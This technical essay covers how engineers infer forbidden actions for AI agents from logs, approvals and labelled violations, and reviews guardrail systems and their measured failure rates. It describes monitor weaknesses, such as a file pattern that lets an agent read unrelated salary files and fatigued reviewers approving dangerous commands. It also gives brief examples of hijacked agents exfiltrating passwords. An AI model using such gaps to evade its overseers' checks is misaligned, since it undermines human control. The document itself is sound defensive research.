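2. For each pair, ask what the verdict depends on. If the current call settles it, one event is enough. If it depends on something that happened earlier, add a flag, and if it depends on an amount or a frequency, add a counter. Decide at the same time when each of them resets and whose sessions it covers.
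3. Fill the fields from tool calls and company systems wherever possible. Use a parser only for facts that exist solely in prose, check a sample by hand and count how often it returns "unknown".
4. Replace names, dates and account numbers with relations, such as "same customer as the caller" or "above this operator's limit".
5. Count the opportunities in each group of cases. By the likelihood formula of Scobee and Sastry, making a rule 1,000 times more likely takes four opportunities if an unconstrained operator would take the forbidden action 88% of the time, 66 if the figure is 10%, and 688 if it is 1%. Where a group is too small, merge it with a neighbour, then run the pairs from step 1 again to make sure that the merger has not put an acceptable case and a forbidden one together.
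6. Fix the fields before looking at the sessions set aside for testing, and keep the raw transcripts. When a later incident turns on a fact that nobody thought to record, the engineer can add the field and convert the old sessions again.

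## Inferring prohibitions from logs that contain only permitted behaviour

The obvious next step after turning transcripts into events is to look for actions that never occur. Most companies have to do this with a permitted-only log, which records months of acceptable work and nothing that anyone refused or punished. Business software records completed steps, but seldom records attempts that a rule or a locked screen stopped. *Robust Process Discovery with Artificial Negative Events* (Goedertier, Martens and colleagues, 2009) describes this as an inherent difficulty of learning procedures from event logs.

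For example, operators at a support desk can check a customer's identity by asking two security questions before they pay a refund. In the desk's log, every refund follows a check. The firm may forbid refunds without a check, but at least four other explanations fit the log.

| Why no refund skips the check | What might be going on | Data that would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Company policy requires the check | Operators' own explanations; cases where skipping would have saved a lot of time |
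| Not needed | Customers had already logged in, so the check took no time | What each case required and how long the check took |
| Not available | The refund form rejects an empty check field | Software settings and permissions on the date of each case |
| Not known | Nobody has noticed that the form accepts an empty field | Training material; what operators do after someone tells them |
| Not habitual | The whole team learned to start with the check | Logs from other teams, other sites and new starters |

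An engineer can rule out "not needed" and "not available" case by case, by dropping the refunds where skipping the check would have saved nothing or the form would have prevented it. Ignorance and habit are harder to rule out because they affect every case an operator handles, so they show up only in comparisons between operators or between the same operators at different times. If refunds without a check occurred every week until 3 March and never again in any team, something changed that day, and the engineer can learn from the software's release notes whether it was the form.

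A form that rejects an empty field may also be the firm's way of enforcing a rule. Agents often call the payment system directly, bypassing the form, and the log can't show whether the firm would want the same limit on those calls. Someone has to find out who configured the form and why. Asking ten operators why they always run the check may settle the question faster than analysing the log.

### Counting opportunities

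An opportunity is an occasion when the action was available and would have helped with the task. For the refund shortcut, an opportunity is a refund where the form would have accepted an empty field and the check took the operator some effort.

Suppose the engineer starts out thinking that there is a probability $q$ of 10% that the firm forbids refunds without a check. Let $p$ be the probability that an operator under no such rule would skip the check at any one opportunity. If operators always obey the rule where it exists, and opportunities are independent, Scobee and Sastry's likelihood ratio gives the probability of a rule after $n$ opportunities with no skipped check:

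$$P(\text{forbidden} \mid n \text{ clean opportunities}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-p)^n}.$$

| Unconstrained rate $p$ | 10 opportunities | 200 opportunities | 2,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 11% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 12% | 45% |

Suppose an engineer starts with a 10% probability that an action is prohibited. If an agent allowed to take the action would do so at 5% of opportunities, then 200 opportunities without the action raise that probability to nearly 100%, while 10 raise it only to about 16%. If the agent would take the action at 0.1% of opportunities, even 200 raise the probability only to about 12%.

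Counting sessions instead of opportunities can greatly overstate the probability that a rule exists. Suppose the log has 10,000 sessions, most of them password resets and delivery questions, and an operator could usefully have skipped the check in only 10. At a rate of 5%, entering 10,000 into the formula makes the rule seem certain, while entering 10 gives the correct probability, 16%.

In process mining, the field that reconstructs business procedures from event logs, the irrelevant sessions are said to satisfy a rule vacuously, because the step that triggers the rule never occurred. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) distinguishes such traces (records of single cases) from those in which the rule was triggered and satisfied. *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) lists three numbers that a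 miner needs for every candidate rule: how often its condition occurred, how often the rule was then fulfilled, and in what share of traces the condition held. These counts are better than a count of sessions, but they can still be too high. For example, a refund triggers the rule about checks even when the customer has already logged in and skipping the check would gain nothing.

An action's absence from the logs is the weakest evidence of a prohibition when the action would be rare anyway, as many catastrophic actions are. If an operator under no rule would take the action in 0.1% of opportunities, the engineer needs about 6,800 opportunities without it to be 99% confident that it is prohibited. If the operator would delete the customer database only once in a million opportunities, the engineer needs about 6.8 million. Few support desks will have a log that long, so the engineer will usually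 need another source for a ban on deleting the database.

The formula also treats $p$ as known. Suppose there is a 10% chance that operators have never noticed the shortcut, in which case they would produce a clean log with or without a rule. Then even an endless clean log can't raise the probability of a rule above 53%. If the chance is 50%, the limit is 18%. Evidence that operators know about the shortcut would raise this limit, which more data of the same kind can't do.

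Habits weaken the evidence too, because one person's choices are not independent. Suppose the average rate of 5% comes from one operator in ten who would skip the check half the time, while the other nine never would. If four operators had 50 opportunities each, there is a 66% chance that none of them would ever skip it, and the clean log raises the probability of a rule only to 14%. If 200 operators had one opportunity each, the probability of a rule would be above 99.9%, as before. An engineer should therefore record how many different people had the opportunity and how often it arose.

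### Estimating the unconstrained rate

A permitted-only log doesn't contain $p$. Scobee and Sastry got their baseline by watching people cross the same floor without the obstacle, but a company can seldom suspend a rule to see what its staff would do. It could instead run an agent on the same tasks without the rule. None of the studies discussed here estimates $p$ this way and then uses it to infer a prohibition, but the procedure follows directly from the likelihood method:

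1. Rebuild the opportunities from the log in a test environment, with the same customer messages and tools but no real payments.
2. Leave the suspected rule out of the agent's instructions, make sure that the software doesn't enforce it, and describe the shortcut in the tool's documentation so that ignorance can't explain the result.
3. Run the agent several times on each opportunity and count how often it takes the shortcut.
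4. Put the whole plausible range of rates into the formula, not just the best estimate.

If the agent skips the check in 50 of 1,000 independent runs, its skip rate is probably between 3.8% and 6.5%. Even at 3.8%, 200 logged opportunities without a skip make the probability of a prohibition 99.6%. If the agent never skips the check in 1,000 runs, the rate is probably below 0.3%. The same 200 opportunities then give a probability of at most 17%, so the log can't settle whether skipping is prohibited.

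Two recent studies of tool privileges come close to the measurement in step 3. One of them, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), examines agents that choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. It adds instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives) telling agents to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same privilege level before escalating. Running the same agent with and without such instructions gives its shortcut rate in both conditions.

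The rate depends on the agent, however. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a base model and a version trained to avoid unnecessary privileges received the same rules, prompt and environment, but the trained version's rate of safe task completion was 34 percentage points higher. Tests with altered prompts suggested that its restraint did not depend on the instructions. Deleting a rule from the prompt therefore doesn't make an agent unconstrained if training has already taught the model a similar constraint. On a separate benchmark, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable under the default prompt, so the rate also depends on the tasks.

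A borrowed rate can also be too high. If an agent skips the check in 5% of opportunities but human operators would skip it in only 0.1%, using the agent's rate raises the estimated probability of a prohibition from the correct 12% to above 99.9%. The procedure is safest when the same model produced the log, for example when a company is examining an agent whose instructions it can't see. For human logs, the agent's rate is at best a rough guide to which shortcuts are tempting.

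### A policy learned from an agent's own runs

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) do not use an unconstrained rate in *AGENTGUARDIAN*. Their system records an agent during a staging phase, when users give it only valid requests, and afterwards blocks tool calls that depart too far from the record. The method assumes that nothing goes wrong during staging, although IT staff can remove rare or odd inputs by hand or with a frequency threshold. In the experiments, the log came from agents working on inputs that the researchers had written.

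AgentGuardian then writes a separate policy for each pair of agent and tool. A research assistant and an IT-support agent may both read files, but they need different files. Each policy limits both the order and the inputs of tool calls.

To restrict the order of tool calls, the system builds a control-flow graph, which has an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one staging session. It also stores the steps that led up to each call. One example agent lists the files in a folder, reads some of them and then searches the internet, so it is not allowed to read a file before listing the folder. The system permits any path that occurred at least once and forbids all others.

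The system can't treat inputs the same way, because a new file name or research topic is normal. It has to generalise:

1. It describes each call by 150 numbers that cover the agent's written reasoning, the tool, the input, the result, and the times and lengths involved.
2. It groups calls with similar descriptions.
3. For each group, it sets limits on the numerical attributes from the values it observed, and turns the text inputs into a regular expression, which is a pattern that a new input must match. The pattern comes from shared beginnings and endings, so a single pattern for the company's domain can replace a long list of staff email addresses.
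4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, merges the draft patterns into a smaller set.

Abaev and colleagues show the resulting policy for the example agent's file-reading tool. It allows reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in the staging log. This is too strict, because nobody had decided that reading a file at 20:30 was wrong. Abaev and colleagues say the file pattern limits the agent to text files in two folders, "Cars" and "AI", but the last alternative in the pattern accepts any path without spaces that ends in ".txt", so the agent could also read a text file of salaries in a personnel folder.

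AgentGuardian enforces the policies by hooking into LiteLLM, a library that connects agents to language models. It allows a call only if the preceding steps follow a path in the graph and the input fits at least one group. Otherwise it raises an alert and sends the model an instruction to stop, and in critical cases it can shut the agent down. The evaluation allowed a factor-of-two tolerance on numerical limits such as processing time, but none on the permitted hours.

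Abaev and colleagues tested two applications that ran on gpt-4.1. The Knowledge Assistant researches a topic, summarises files and emails the result. IT Support diagnoses and repairs simulated computer faults. For each application, they used 60 legitimate inputs in the staging phase, then tested with another 40 legitimate inputs and 10 that should trigger a violation.

| Application | Violations caught | Legitimate requests falsely blocked | Legitimate requests that failed through model error |
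|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Assistant | 10 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| IT Support | 8 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Both | 18 of 20 (90%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

In the six model errors, the agent invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools, and the system flagged the calls. Blocking them was reasonable, but a user would still have seen 14 of 80 legitimate requests fail. Half of the false blocks involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other half involved legitimate sequences of steps that had not occurred in staging.

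With only 20 violations, a measured detection rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 97%. Some of the violations were also easy to catch. Abaev and colleagues' examples include an email address with two @ signs, which an ordinary format check would reject. Others are more realistic, such as a complaint about a slow computer that includes a command to list every user on the network. Unwritten rules usually cover well-formed, routine-looking requests that the company forbids, and none of the printed examples is of this kind.

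Unexpectedly, patterns built from 10 samples accepted almost any text, while those built from 60 were much tighter, presumably because a small and varied sample has no common structure to extract. More data loosens the graph, however, since each new path permits more. With the smaller gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 24 Knowledge Assistant runs and 13 IT Support runs on legitimate inputs went wrong, and Abaev and colleagues found that a weak model's planning errors carry over into the learned policy.

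### Access rules mined from sparse logs

Companies with thousands of employees had a similar problem long before they used agents. They wanted to replace many individual permissions with a few general rules, and often the best available record was a log of who had opened what. The rules refer to attributes, as in "a member of a project may read its schedule", so they also cover people and files that the log doesn't mention, and the system refuses any request that no rule permits.

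Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, observe that a log gives only a lower bound on what people may do, because nobody uses every permission they have. Their algorithm looks for a short set of rules that covers the log, with a penalty for each permission the rules grant beyond it. In one example, the log's three entries record a professor adding scores to a course's gradebook, the professor reading the scores, and a teaching assistant adding scores. The algorithm recovers the true rule, that anyone who teaches a course may add and read its scores. This rule also lets the assistant read scores, although no log entry records the assistant doing so.

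The penalty depends on the log's completeness, meaning the share of true permissions that appear in it at least once. In a nearly complete log, a missing permission is probably one that the person doesn't have, so the algorithm should rarely grant it. Like the unconstrained rate in the refund example, completeness determines how strongly a gap in the log suggests that the person lacks the permission, and someone has to estimate it from information outside the log. Rough estimates were good enough in Xu and Stoller's tests. When the true figure was 80%, estimates between 70% and 90% changed the overlap between mined and true policies by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

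Xu and Stoller simulated these logs from known policies rather than collecting them from people or agents, which let them compare the mined policies with the true ones. From complete logs, the algorithm exactly recovered all four handwritten policies, which were for a university, a healthcare provider, project management and a video service. When the logs contained 60% of the true permissions, the overlap between the mined and true permissions averaged 0.95, whereas a policy that granted only what was in the log would score 0.6. Fewer than 3% of the permissions in the mined policies were wrong.

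Human logs are usually much sparser. Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018), in *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*, introduced Rhapsody, an algorithm for logs that cover less than 10% of all possible requests. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, describes it in full and tests it on two logs of Amazon users and one of students entering a computer lab at ETH Zurich. Fewer than 7% of users in one Amazon log had ever requested any given permission, compared with fewer than 10% in the other and fewer than 1% in the student log. The logs are not strictly permitted-only, but the systems had granted more than 95% of the requests.

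The danger with such logs is inferring a rule that looks well supported overall but permits something nobody has done. Cotrini Jimenez gives an example with 48 employees in two countries. Three quarters of the French employees have requested and received access, but a rule that admits all French employees would also admit French technicians, none of whom has ever requested it. A smaller share of engineers, two thirds, have received access, but they include many in each country.

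Earlier algorithms rated a rule by its confidence, the share of the requests it covers that appear in the log as granted. They ranked the French rule (0.75) above the engineers' rule (0.67). Rhapsody instead rates a rule by its reliability, which is its lowest confidence in any sizeable subgroup. The French rule scores 0 because none of the technicians' requests it covers appear as granted, while the engineers' rule scores 0.5. Rhapsody outputs the shortest rules whose reliability exceeds a threshold and that cover no denied request.

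On the Amazon logs, the policies mined by Xu and Stoller's algorithm scored 0 in most cases on a measure of how well a policy grants legitimate requests while granting few others. Rhapsody granted more than 80% of held-out legitimate requests in most cases across the thesis's datasets, with almost no false approvals. Xu and Stoller's good results at 60% don't contradict these findings, because their percentage is a share of true permissions, while Cotrini Jimenez's is a share of all possible requests.

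The usual test of a mined policy sets aside part of the log and checks whether the policy decides those requests correctly. This would have missed the problem with the French technicians, because a log of normal work contains hardly any of the requests that a malicious employee would make. Cotrini Jimenez therefore also penalises a policy according to how many unlogged requests it grants, even if the organisation's true policy permits them. The penalty is justified because a wrong refusal soon leads to a complaint, whereas a wrong permission can go unnoticed until someone abuses it. Rhapsody's scores are therefore evidence of caution on unlogged requests, but they can't show that the organisation forbade those requests.

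When a program's code contains the rules, a tool can look for rare cases directly instead of waiting for them to appear in a log. *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications* (Zhang, Bali and colleagues, 2026) describes Ote, a tool that runs a web application repeatedly with inputs chosen to force it down different paths, and records which database queries it makes under which conditions. On three real applications, the extracted policies exposed errors in handwritten ones, including some that revealed sensitive data to the wrong users. A language-model agent has no comparable set of code branches to explore, but an engineer can apply the same idea by designing tasks in which an action that may be prohibited would be useful.

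### "Never" rules in process mining

Process mining can produce explicit prohibitions, using templates in its rule languages. *Imposing Rules in Process Discovery* (2024) defines two of these templates. "Not-co-existence" means that two activities never occur in the same case, and "not-succession" means that one never occurs after the other. Programs such as Declare Miner and MINERful can search a log for such rules.

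A search like this finds many false prohibitions among rare actions. Suppose two unrelated actions each occur in 1% of sessions. In a log of 1,000 sessions, there is a 90% chance that they never occur together, so a rule against combining them would fit the log. With 20 such actions there are 190 pairs, and about 172 of them would look forbidden. If each action occurred in 30% of sessions, a pair would occur together in about 90 sessions by chance, so a pair that never did would need an explanation.

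Even a log of more than a hundred traces can suggest a false rule. *Log Skeletons* (2018) describes a method that classified 194 of 200 test traces correctly in a contest, where fully automated competitors got between 139 and 153 right. In two of its six errors, the method rejected an acceptable trace because one activity had always come before another in the relevant training data (113 traces for one case and 112 for the other), and it treated that order as a rule. According to the paper, that many traces were enough to justify the conclusion. But an order that occurs in 2% of traces has about a one-in-ten chance of being missing from 113 of them.

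Goedertier and colleagues add negative examples to a log that records only what happened. At each point in a trace, their program takes each activity that did not happen next and searches for a similar trace in which it did. If it finds none, it inserts an artificial negative event, which records that the activity could not have happened there. An ordinary classifier can then learn rules from the real and artificial events together.

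This works only if the log shows everything that is possible, which Goedertier and colleagues call the completeness assumption. They point out that most process-discovery algorithms rely on it implicitly. The assumption fails for work that people can do in many orders. Five tasks that can happen in any order give 120 sequences, and if the whole set can repeat once, there are 14,520. Their program therefore compares only a short stretch of recent steps, takes account of tasks known to be independent, and can insert just a fraction of the possible negative events. After comparing it with four other algorithms on 34 artificial logs, they concluded that it tolerates noise and can handle incomplete logs.

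### Two defaults

Chesani, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2021) observe in *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* that methods which learn only from good examples need heuristics to decide about unseen behaviour, which can range from accepting all of it to rejecting all of it. (Their own method also uses a set of bad or unusual traces.) AgentGuardian's graph and Goedertier and colleagues' negative events are near the rejecting end, because after some generalisation they forbid whatever was not seen. Scobee and Sastry's method forbids only actions that were available and attractive but never happened. The VEPA system of Nguyen and colleagues is similarly cautious, since a new rule takes effect only after enough labelled feedback supports it.

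The first approach is a poor account of what the company forbids, because it turns every habit and coincidence into a rule. It makes more sense as a defence against attackers. Someone who hijacks an agent will probably make it do things that normal work doesn't involve, and the defender can block them without knowing whether a rule against them ever existed. The drawback is false blocks, such as the one in ten that AgentGuardian produced.

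A company can choose between the two for each action by comparing costs. Let $P$ be the probability that the action is forbidden, $H$ the harm if the agent does it anyway, and $B$ the cost of blocking it wrongly. Blocking is worthwhile when

$$P \cdot H > (1-P) \cdot B .$$

Suppose a false block costs €5 of a supervisor's time. If an action could do €10,000 of damage, blocking it is worthwhile once the probability that it is prohibited exceeds 0.05%, so the starting estimate of 10% is enough without any log. For an unusual reply template that would cause €1 of embarrassment, the probability has to exceed 83%, which requires a long list of clean opportunities. The log contains almost no evidence about rare catastrophic actions, but their potential harm justifies blocking them or asking a person first. Inference from logs is most useful for actions that come up often and could do moderate harm.

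### Using a human's log to limit an agent

A log of human work reflects what was convenient for humans. Support operators rarely export 10,000 customer records by hand because it would take weeks, so their log doesn't show whether the firm forbids it. An agent can do it with one short script. Even if bulk export were allowed, humans would almost never do it, while an agent may do it often, so the log is least informative about the actions where the agent is most likely to cause trouble. If the default is to allow any action that the log gives no evidence against, the agent would be allowed to export the records.

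Other limits on human operators' behaviour serve no purpose for an agent. Operators work office hours, skip tedious searches and use only the few tools they know best. A system that forbids any behaviour missing from the logs would impose all these limits on the agent, much as AgentGuardian's policy did with the time of day.

Xu and Stoller's lower bound also does not carry over from human operators to agents. A log shows what a particular person was allowed to do, and the firm may have allowed it because that person was trained, could be held responsible, or would recognise a suspicious caller. If an experienced operator waives the identity check for a regular customer whose voice they know, the log shows a permitted refund with no check. An agent that copies it will pay anyone who knows the customer's name. When a permission depends on who acts, the engineer has to record the actor's role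 in the event, and human demonstrations are then evidence only of what the human role permits.

An agent's own log avoids most of these mismatches because the same kind of actor produced it, but it has a different bias. If the model's training makes it decline certain requests, they will be missing from the log whether or not the company objects to them. If the company switches to another model, the old log no longer shows what the new agent would do without a rule. The engineer should then repeat the staging phase to re-estimate the unconstrained rates.

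## Learning from approvals, denials and labelled violations

Unlike a permitted-only log, a judged log includes attempts that somebody stopped or that a reviewer later marked as unsafe. Suppose a support operator tries to refund €180 through the override route and a supervisor rejects it. That entry rules out several innocent explanations for a log with no override refunds, because this operator knew about the override, had access to it and wanted to use it.

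One denial multiplies the odds that the refund was forbidden by the likelihood ratio $d/f$, where $d$ is the probability that the supervisor rejects a forbidden refund and $f$ is the probability that the supervisor rejects a permitted one. If supervisors stop 90% of forbidden refunds and wrongly stop 1% of permitted ones, the factor is 90, which raises a starting probability of 10% to 91%. Clean opportunities, where the operator could have used the override but didn't, can produce the same factor, but it takes 88 of them if an unconstrained operator would use the override 5% of the time, and about 4,500 if the rate is 0.1%. The engineer doesn't need to know that rate to interpret a denial.

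But the denial doesn't show why the refund was rejected. If the event has eight fields, 255 different rules that each require particular values in one or more fields would forbid it. An approved refund that is identical except for a supervisor's authorisation eliminates every rule that ignores authorisation, which leaves 128. If the same rule explains a second denial, with a different actor and purpose, only the 32 rules that ignore both fields remain.

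Learning constraints from approvals and denials is ordinary supervised rule learning, in which a program looks for a short rule that covers the denied cases and none of the approved ones. It requires correct labels attached to the right steps, but no reward function and no assumption that the operator was close to optimal.

### Editing expert rules

Few companies start without any rules. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, begin with rules that experts wrote for an agent and use labelled traces to correct them. Each label applies to a whole trace, since a reviewer often knows that a session went wrong without knowing where. The system repeats five steps:

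1. Run the current rules over the labelled traces. A trace counts as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events.
2. Collect the errors, which are safe traces that a rule flagged and unsafe traces that every rule missed.
3. Pass the errors to a solver for inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that finds logical rules from examples. The solver looks for the smallest combination of predicates that holds in every missed violation and in none of the false alarms.
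4. Use those predicates to build candidate edits. An edit can add a condition, add an exception, drop a condition or add a new rule beside the old one.
5. Score each candidate on the labelled traces and keep the best one if it improves on the current rules. Otherwise, stop.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag). It equals 1 only if both are perfect.

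Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a rule that blocks every destructive file operation. The rule also stops an agent from deleting its own temporary files, which reviewers consider safe. The predicate "the file is temporary" identifies these false alarms, so the system adds it as an exception. The rule still misses deletions through `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function that removes a whole folder, so the system then adds a second rule that blocks any use of that function. Because the exception applies only to the first rule, the second blocks an agent from using `shutil.rmtree` even on a temporary folder. The system can correct this only after someone labels such a case.

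Another of their examples shows the limits of rules that fire on single events. A script reads credentials in one step and contacts an outside host in another. The solver correctly identifies both predicates, but a rule that requires both on the same event would never fire. Ma and colleagues note that a predicate can encode history, so an engineer could supply one such as "this session has already read credentials", like the approval flag for refunds.

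The evaluation used 291 traces, 191 from agents running code and 100 from simulated household robots. The robot traces average about five events and the code traces only 1.4, so it was usually fairly clear which step was at fault. A language model generated the safe code traces and was told to make them resemble the unsafe ones without triggering security predicates, which probably made the two groups easier to separate with predicates.

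| F1 | Code execution | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules before editing | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| Edited rules, headline result | 0.980 | 0.933 |
| Edited rules, 70% of traces used for learning | 0.973 | 0.889 |
| Edited rules, 30% held out | 0.957 | 0.842 |

Ma and colleagues' own counts don't support their description of the headline scores, 0.98 and 0.93, as results on held-out traces. The headline household result covers all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset. Both scores also appear as the end points of learning curves measured on the traces used for learning. In the code domain, the headline precision of 0.960 with two false alarms implies 48 unsafe traces, while the results for the comparison methods imply 38. The scores to rely on are therefore 0.957 and 0.842, from a separate test with a random 70/30 split.

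These are still large improvements on the expert rules. But the held-out household result is less impressive than it looks. With 30 test traces, its precision of 0.800 and recall of 0.889 are consistent with rules that catch 16 of 18 unsafe traces but also flag 4 of 12 safe ones. A language-model classifier that saw five examples of each kind scored 0.881 on household traces, although on a different test set. The stronger argument for rules over a classifier is that people can read and correct them. Ten practitioners rated the rules 4.83 out of 5 for ease of modification, against 2.73 for the classifier.

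The ablation, which removes one component at a time, suggests that the solver contributes most to performance. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a simpler ranking of predicates, F1 in the code domain fell from 0.98 to 0.20. Limiting the system to one edit at a time reduced F1 to 0.72. These scores were measured on the traces used for learning, and the search began from a rule that never fired. In the household version, which started from the expert rules as a company would, F1 fell only from 0.933 to 0.758.

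### Waiting for more evidence

AutoSpec accepts an edit as soon as it improves the score, even if only one label supports it. VEPA, by Nguyen and colleagues, accepts a new rule only after it has passed logical checks and enough labelled cases support it.

After each batch of feedback, a language model receives the cases that the current rules got wrong and proposes a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. An ordinary program then checks the patched rules for conflicts. For example, "refuse refunds over €100" and "allow refunds to the customer who placed the order" conflict because one refund can match both. If the program finds a conflict, it rejects the patch and returns the conflicting pair to the model for its next attempt.

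Patches that pass get one score for repairing errors and another for preserving decisions that were already correct. The system tries up to 30 patches, discards any that another patch beats on both scores, and picks the one whose lower score is highest. It would therefore pick a patch that scores 0.8 on both over one that scores 0.9 for repairs and 0.7 for preservation.

The chosen rules still don't take effect immediately. For each rule, the system estimates an error rate $q$, the share of matching events on which the rule gives the wrong decision. It starts by treating all error rates as equally likely. After $s$ labels that agree with the rule and none that contradict it,

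$$P(q > 5\%) = 0.95^{\,s+1}.$$

The rule becomes active once the probability that it is wrong more than 5% of the time drops below 50%. This takes 13 agreeing labels if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. Later contradictions can deactivate the rule. The standard is lenient, because a newly activated rule still has almost a 50% chance of being wrong more often than that 5% limit. Requiring 95% confidence would take 58 agreeing labels with no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the estimate is optimistic because the cases that inspired a rule also count as evidence for it.

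Even 13 labels are too many to wait for if each one records a deleted customer database. The system allows different thresholds for refusals and permissions, so a company could let refusals take effect sooner when the possible harm is large.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three collections of agent transcripts, with 3,293 examples in total. VEPA started with no rules, and after each round it saw the labels for half of the examples. It finished with the highest F1 on all three collections. It scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety, 0.02 above the next-best method, and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.09 above the next best. These scores count only the events that an active rule covered, which were 80% to 89% of all events by the last round. When a language model decided the remaining events, the combined system still did best.

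On a mixture of all three collections, VEPA scored 0.86, and the best competitor, a system that stores its lessons as text, scored 0.80. With feedback on only 5% of examples, VEPA scored 0.79. Updates to its rules reversed 3.8% of previously correct decisions, compared with 8.5% for the competitor. Removing the logical checks lowered F1 by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by only 0.03, so most of the benefit came from filtering out bad patches rather than from waiting for evidence.

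To test the effect of corrupted feedback, Nguyen and colleagues flipped each label with a probability of 10%. VEPA's F1 fell to 0.81, while its two text-based competitors scored 0.77 and 0.76. In another test, they corrupted labels only for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads. VEPA scored 0.83 and the next-best method scored 0.81.

The result with random flips again covers only events that an active rule decided, so it may miss a drop in the number of such events. If 10% of labels are wrong, they will eventually contradict even a perfect rule in about 10% of its cases. That is twice the permitted error rate, so the rule should lose its authority and more events should go to the fallback.

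### Finding the step that went wrong

When a reviewer marks a 40-step session as unsafe, up to 39 of those steps may be harmless. A learner that treats every step as a violation will learn to prohibit harmless actions, as happened with the safe moves in Chua, Wang and Yao's grid experiment. VEPA avoids this problem by having its parser reduce each trace to the one event that determined whether the trace was safe. A language model therefore makes the hardest judgement, and the later checks can't correct the error if it picks the wrong event.

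In *Traversal-as-Policy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) identify the actions that trigger a violation by experiment. Their agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where automatic monitors report forbidden actions, such as writing outside the permitted folders. After a violation, the system restores saved snapshots and replays parts of the session, using a binary search to find the earliest point at which a monitor reports a violation. This takes about six replays for 40 steps. The system then trims actions from the beginning and end for as long as the violation still occurs, leaving the shortest unbroken run of actions that triggers it.

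Suppose an agent reads a company's documentation, runs some tests, opens a file of passwords, compresses it and uploads the archive. The alarm still goes off when the system replays the session without the first two steps, so the system drops them. The alarm does not go off when the system leaves out opening the password file. The smallest unsafe window therefore runs from opening that file to the upload, and reading documentation and running tests are not labelled unsafe.

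The system records the facts of each risky action in the window, including file paths, network destinations and up to four earlier risky actions. A language model then writes a short program that must reject every recorded violation. The program may reject at most 1% of a stored sample of harmless actions, or 2% if it applies only at one stage of a task. Accepted programs gate later tool calls.

On 500 software-repair tasks, an agent without these protections committed violations in 14. With gates that applied everywhere, including a separate safety classifier, the number fell to 4. It fell to 1 when the system also guided the agent along sequences of steps that had worked before. On 812 web tasks, the corresponding numbers were 28, 7 and 2. The logs came from other benchmarks, so the gates were not simply fitted to the test tasks. However, these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of finding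 the smallest window.

The method works only if replaying a session gives the same verdict each time. An engineer can replay a session of files and commands this way, but not a conversation with an angry customer. Violations that consist of skipping a step are also difficult. If an agent pays a large refund without approval, the smallest window may contain only the payment, so the gate can detect the violation only if its recorded facts include an approval flag.

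Li and colleagues never let an updated gate allow an action that an earlier version rejected as unsafe. This keeps real violations blocked, but it would also make a mistaken label permanent. The policy is reasonable for labels from automatic monitors, but VEPA's practice of deactivating contradicted rules is safer for hurried decisions by human supervisors.

A simpler way to locate the fault is to collect a verdict on each action as it happens. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a safety classifier on feedback about individual events, penalising missed risks more than false alarms. In a stream of 1,024 tasks, this training reduced the share with an unsafe outcome from 18.0% to 14.0%, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more precise labels from that of extra training. Permission prompts produce such labels without a separate review, since each answer concerns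 one tool call. Ma and colleagues suggest using them to keep rules up to date, but the people answering the prompts may not be paying attention.

### How much an approval is worth

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of the coding agent Claude Code stop paying close attention after approving many actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth reading.

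Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

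Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had no files of their own to lose. Real users may be more careful, but the decline over a session is consistent with habitual clicking.

A rough calculation shows how informative such labels are. Suppose reviewers reject 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones, and a command has a 10% chance of being forbidden. An approval lowers that chance only to 9%. A denial raises it to about 33%, much less than the 91% for the attentive supervisor. It would take 21 independent approvals to bring the chance below 1%, and repeated approvals by the same tired reviewer are not independent.

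These errors are also worse for rule learning than the random flips in Nguyen and colleagues' test, because about three quarters of them are on dangerous commands, which are only a tenth of all commands. If 86% of the labels on dangerous commands are approvals, AutoSpec would treat a correct rule against those commands as causing false alarms and look for exceptions to it. VEPA would activate neither a rule that refuses them nor one that allows them, because more than 5% of the labels would contradict either rule. But if tired reviewers approve 95% of dangerous commands, VEPA would be close to activating a rule that allows them.

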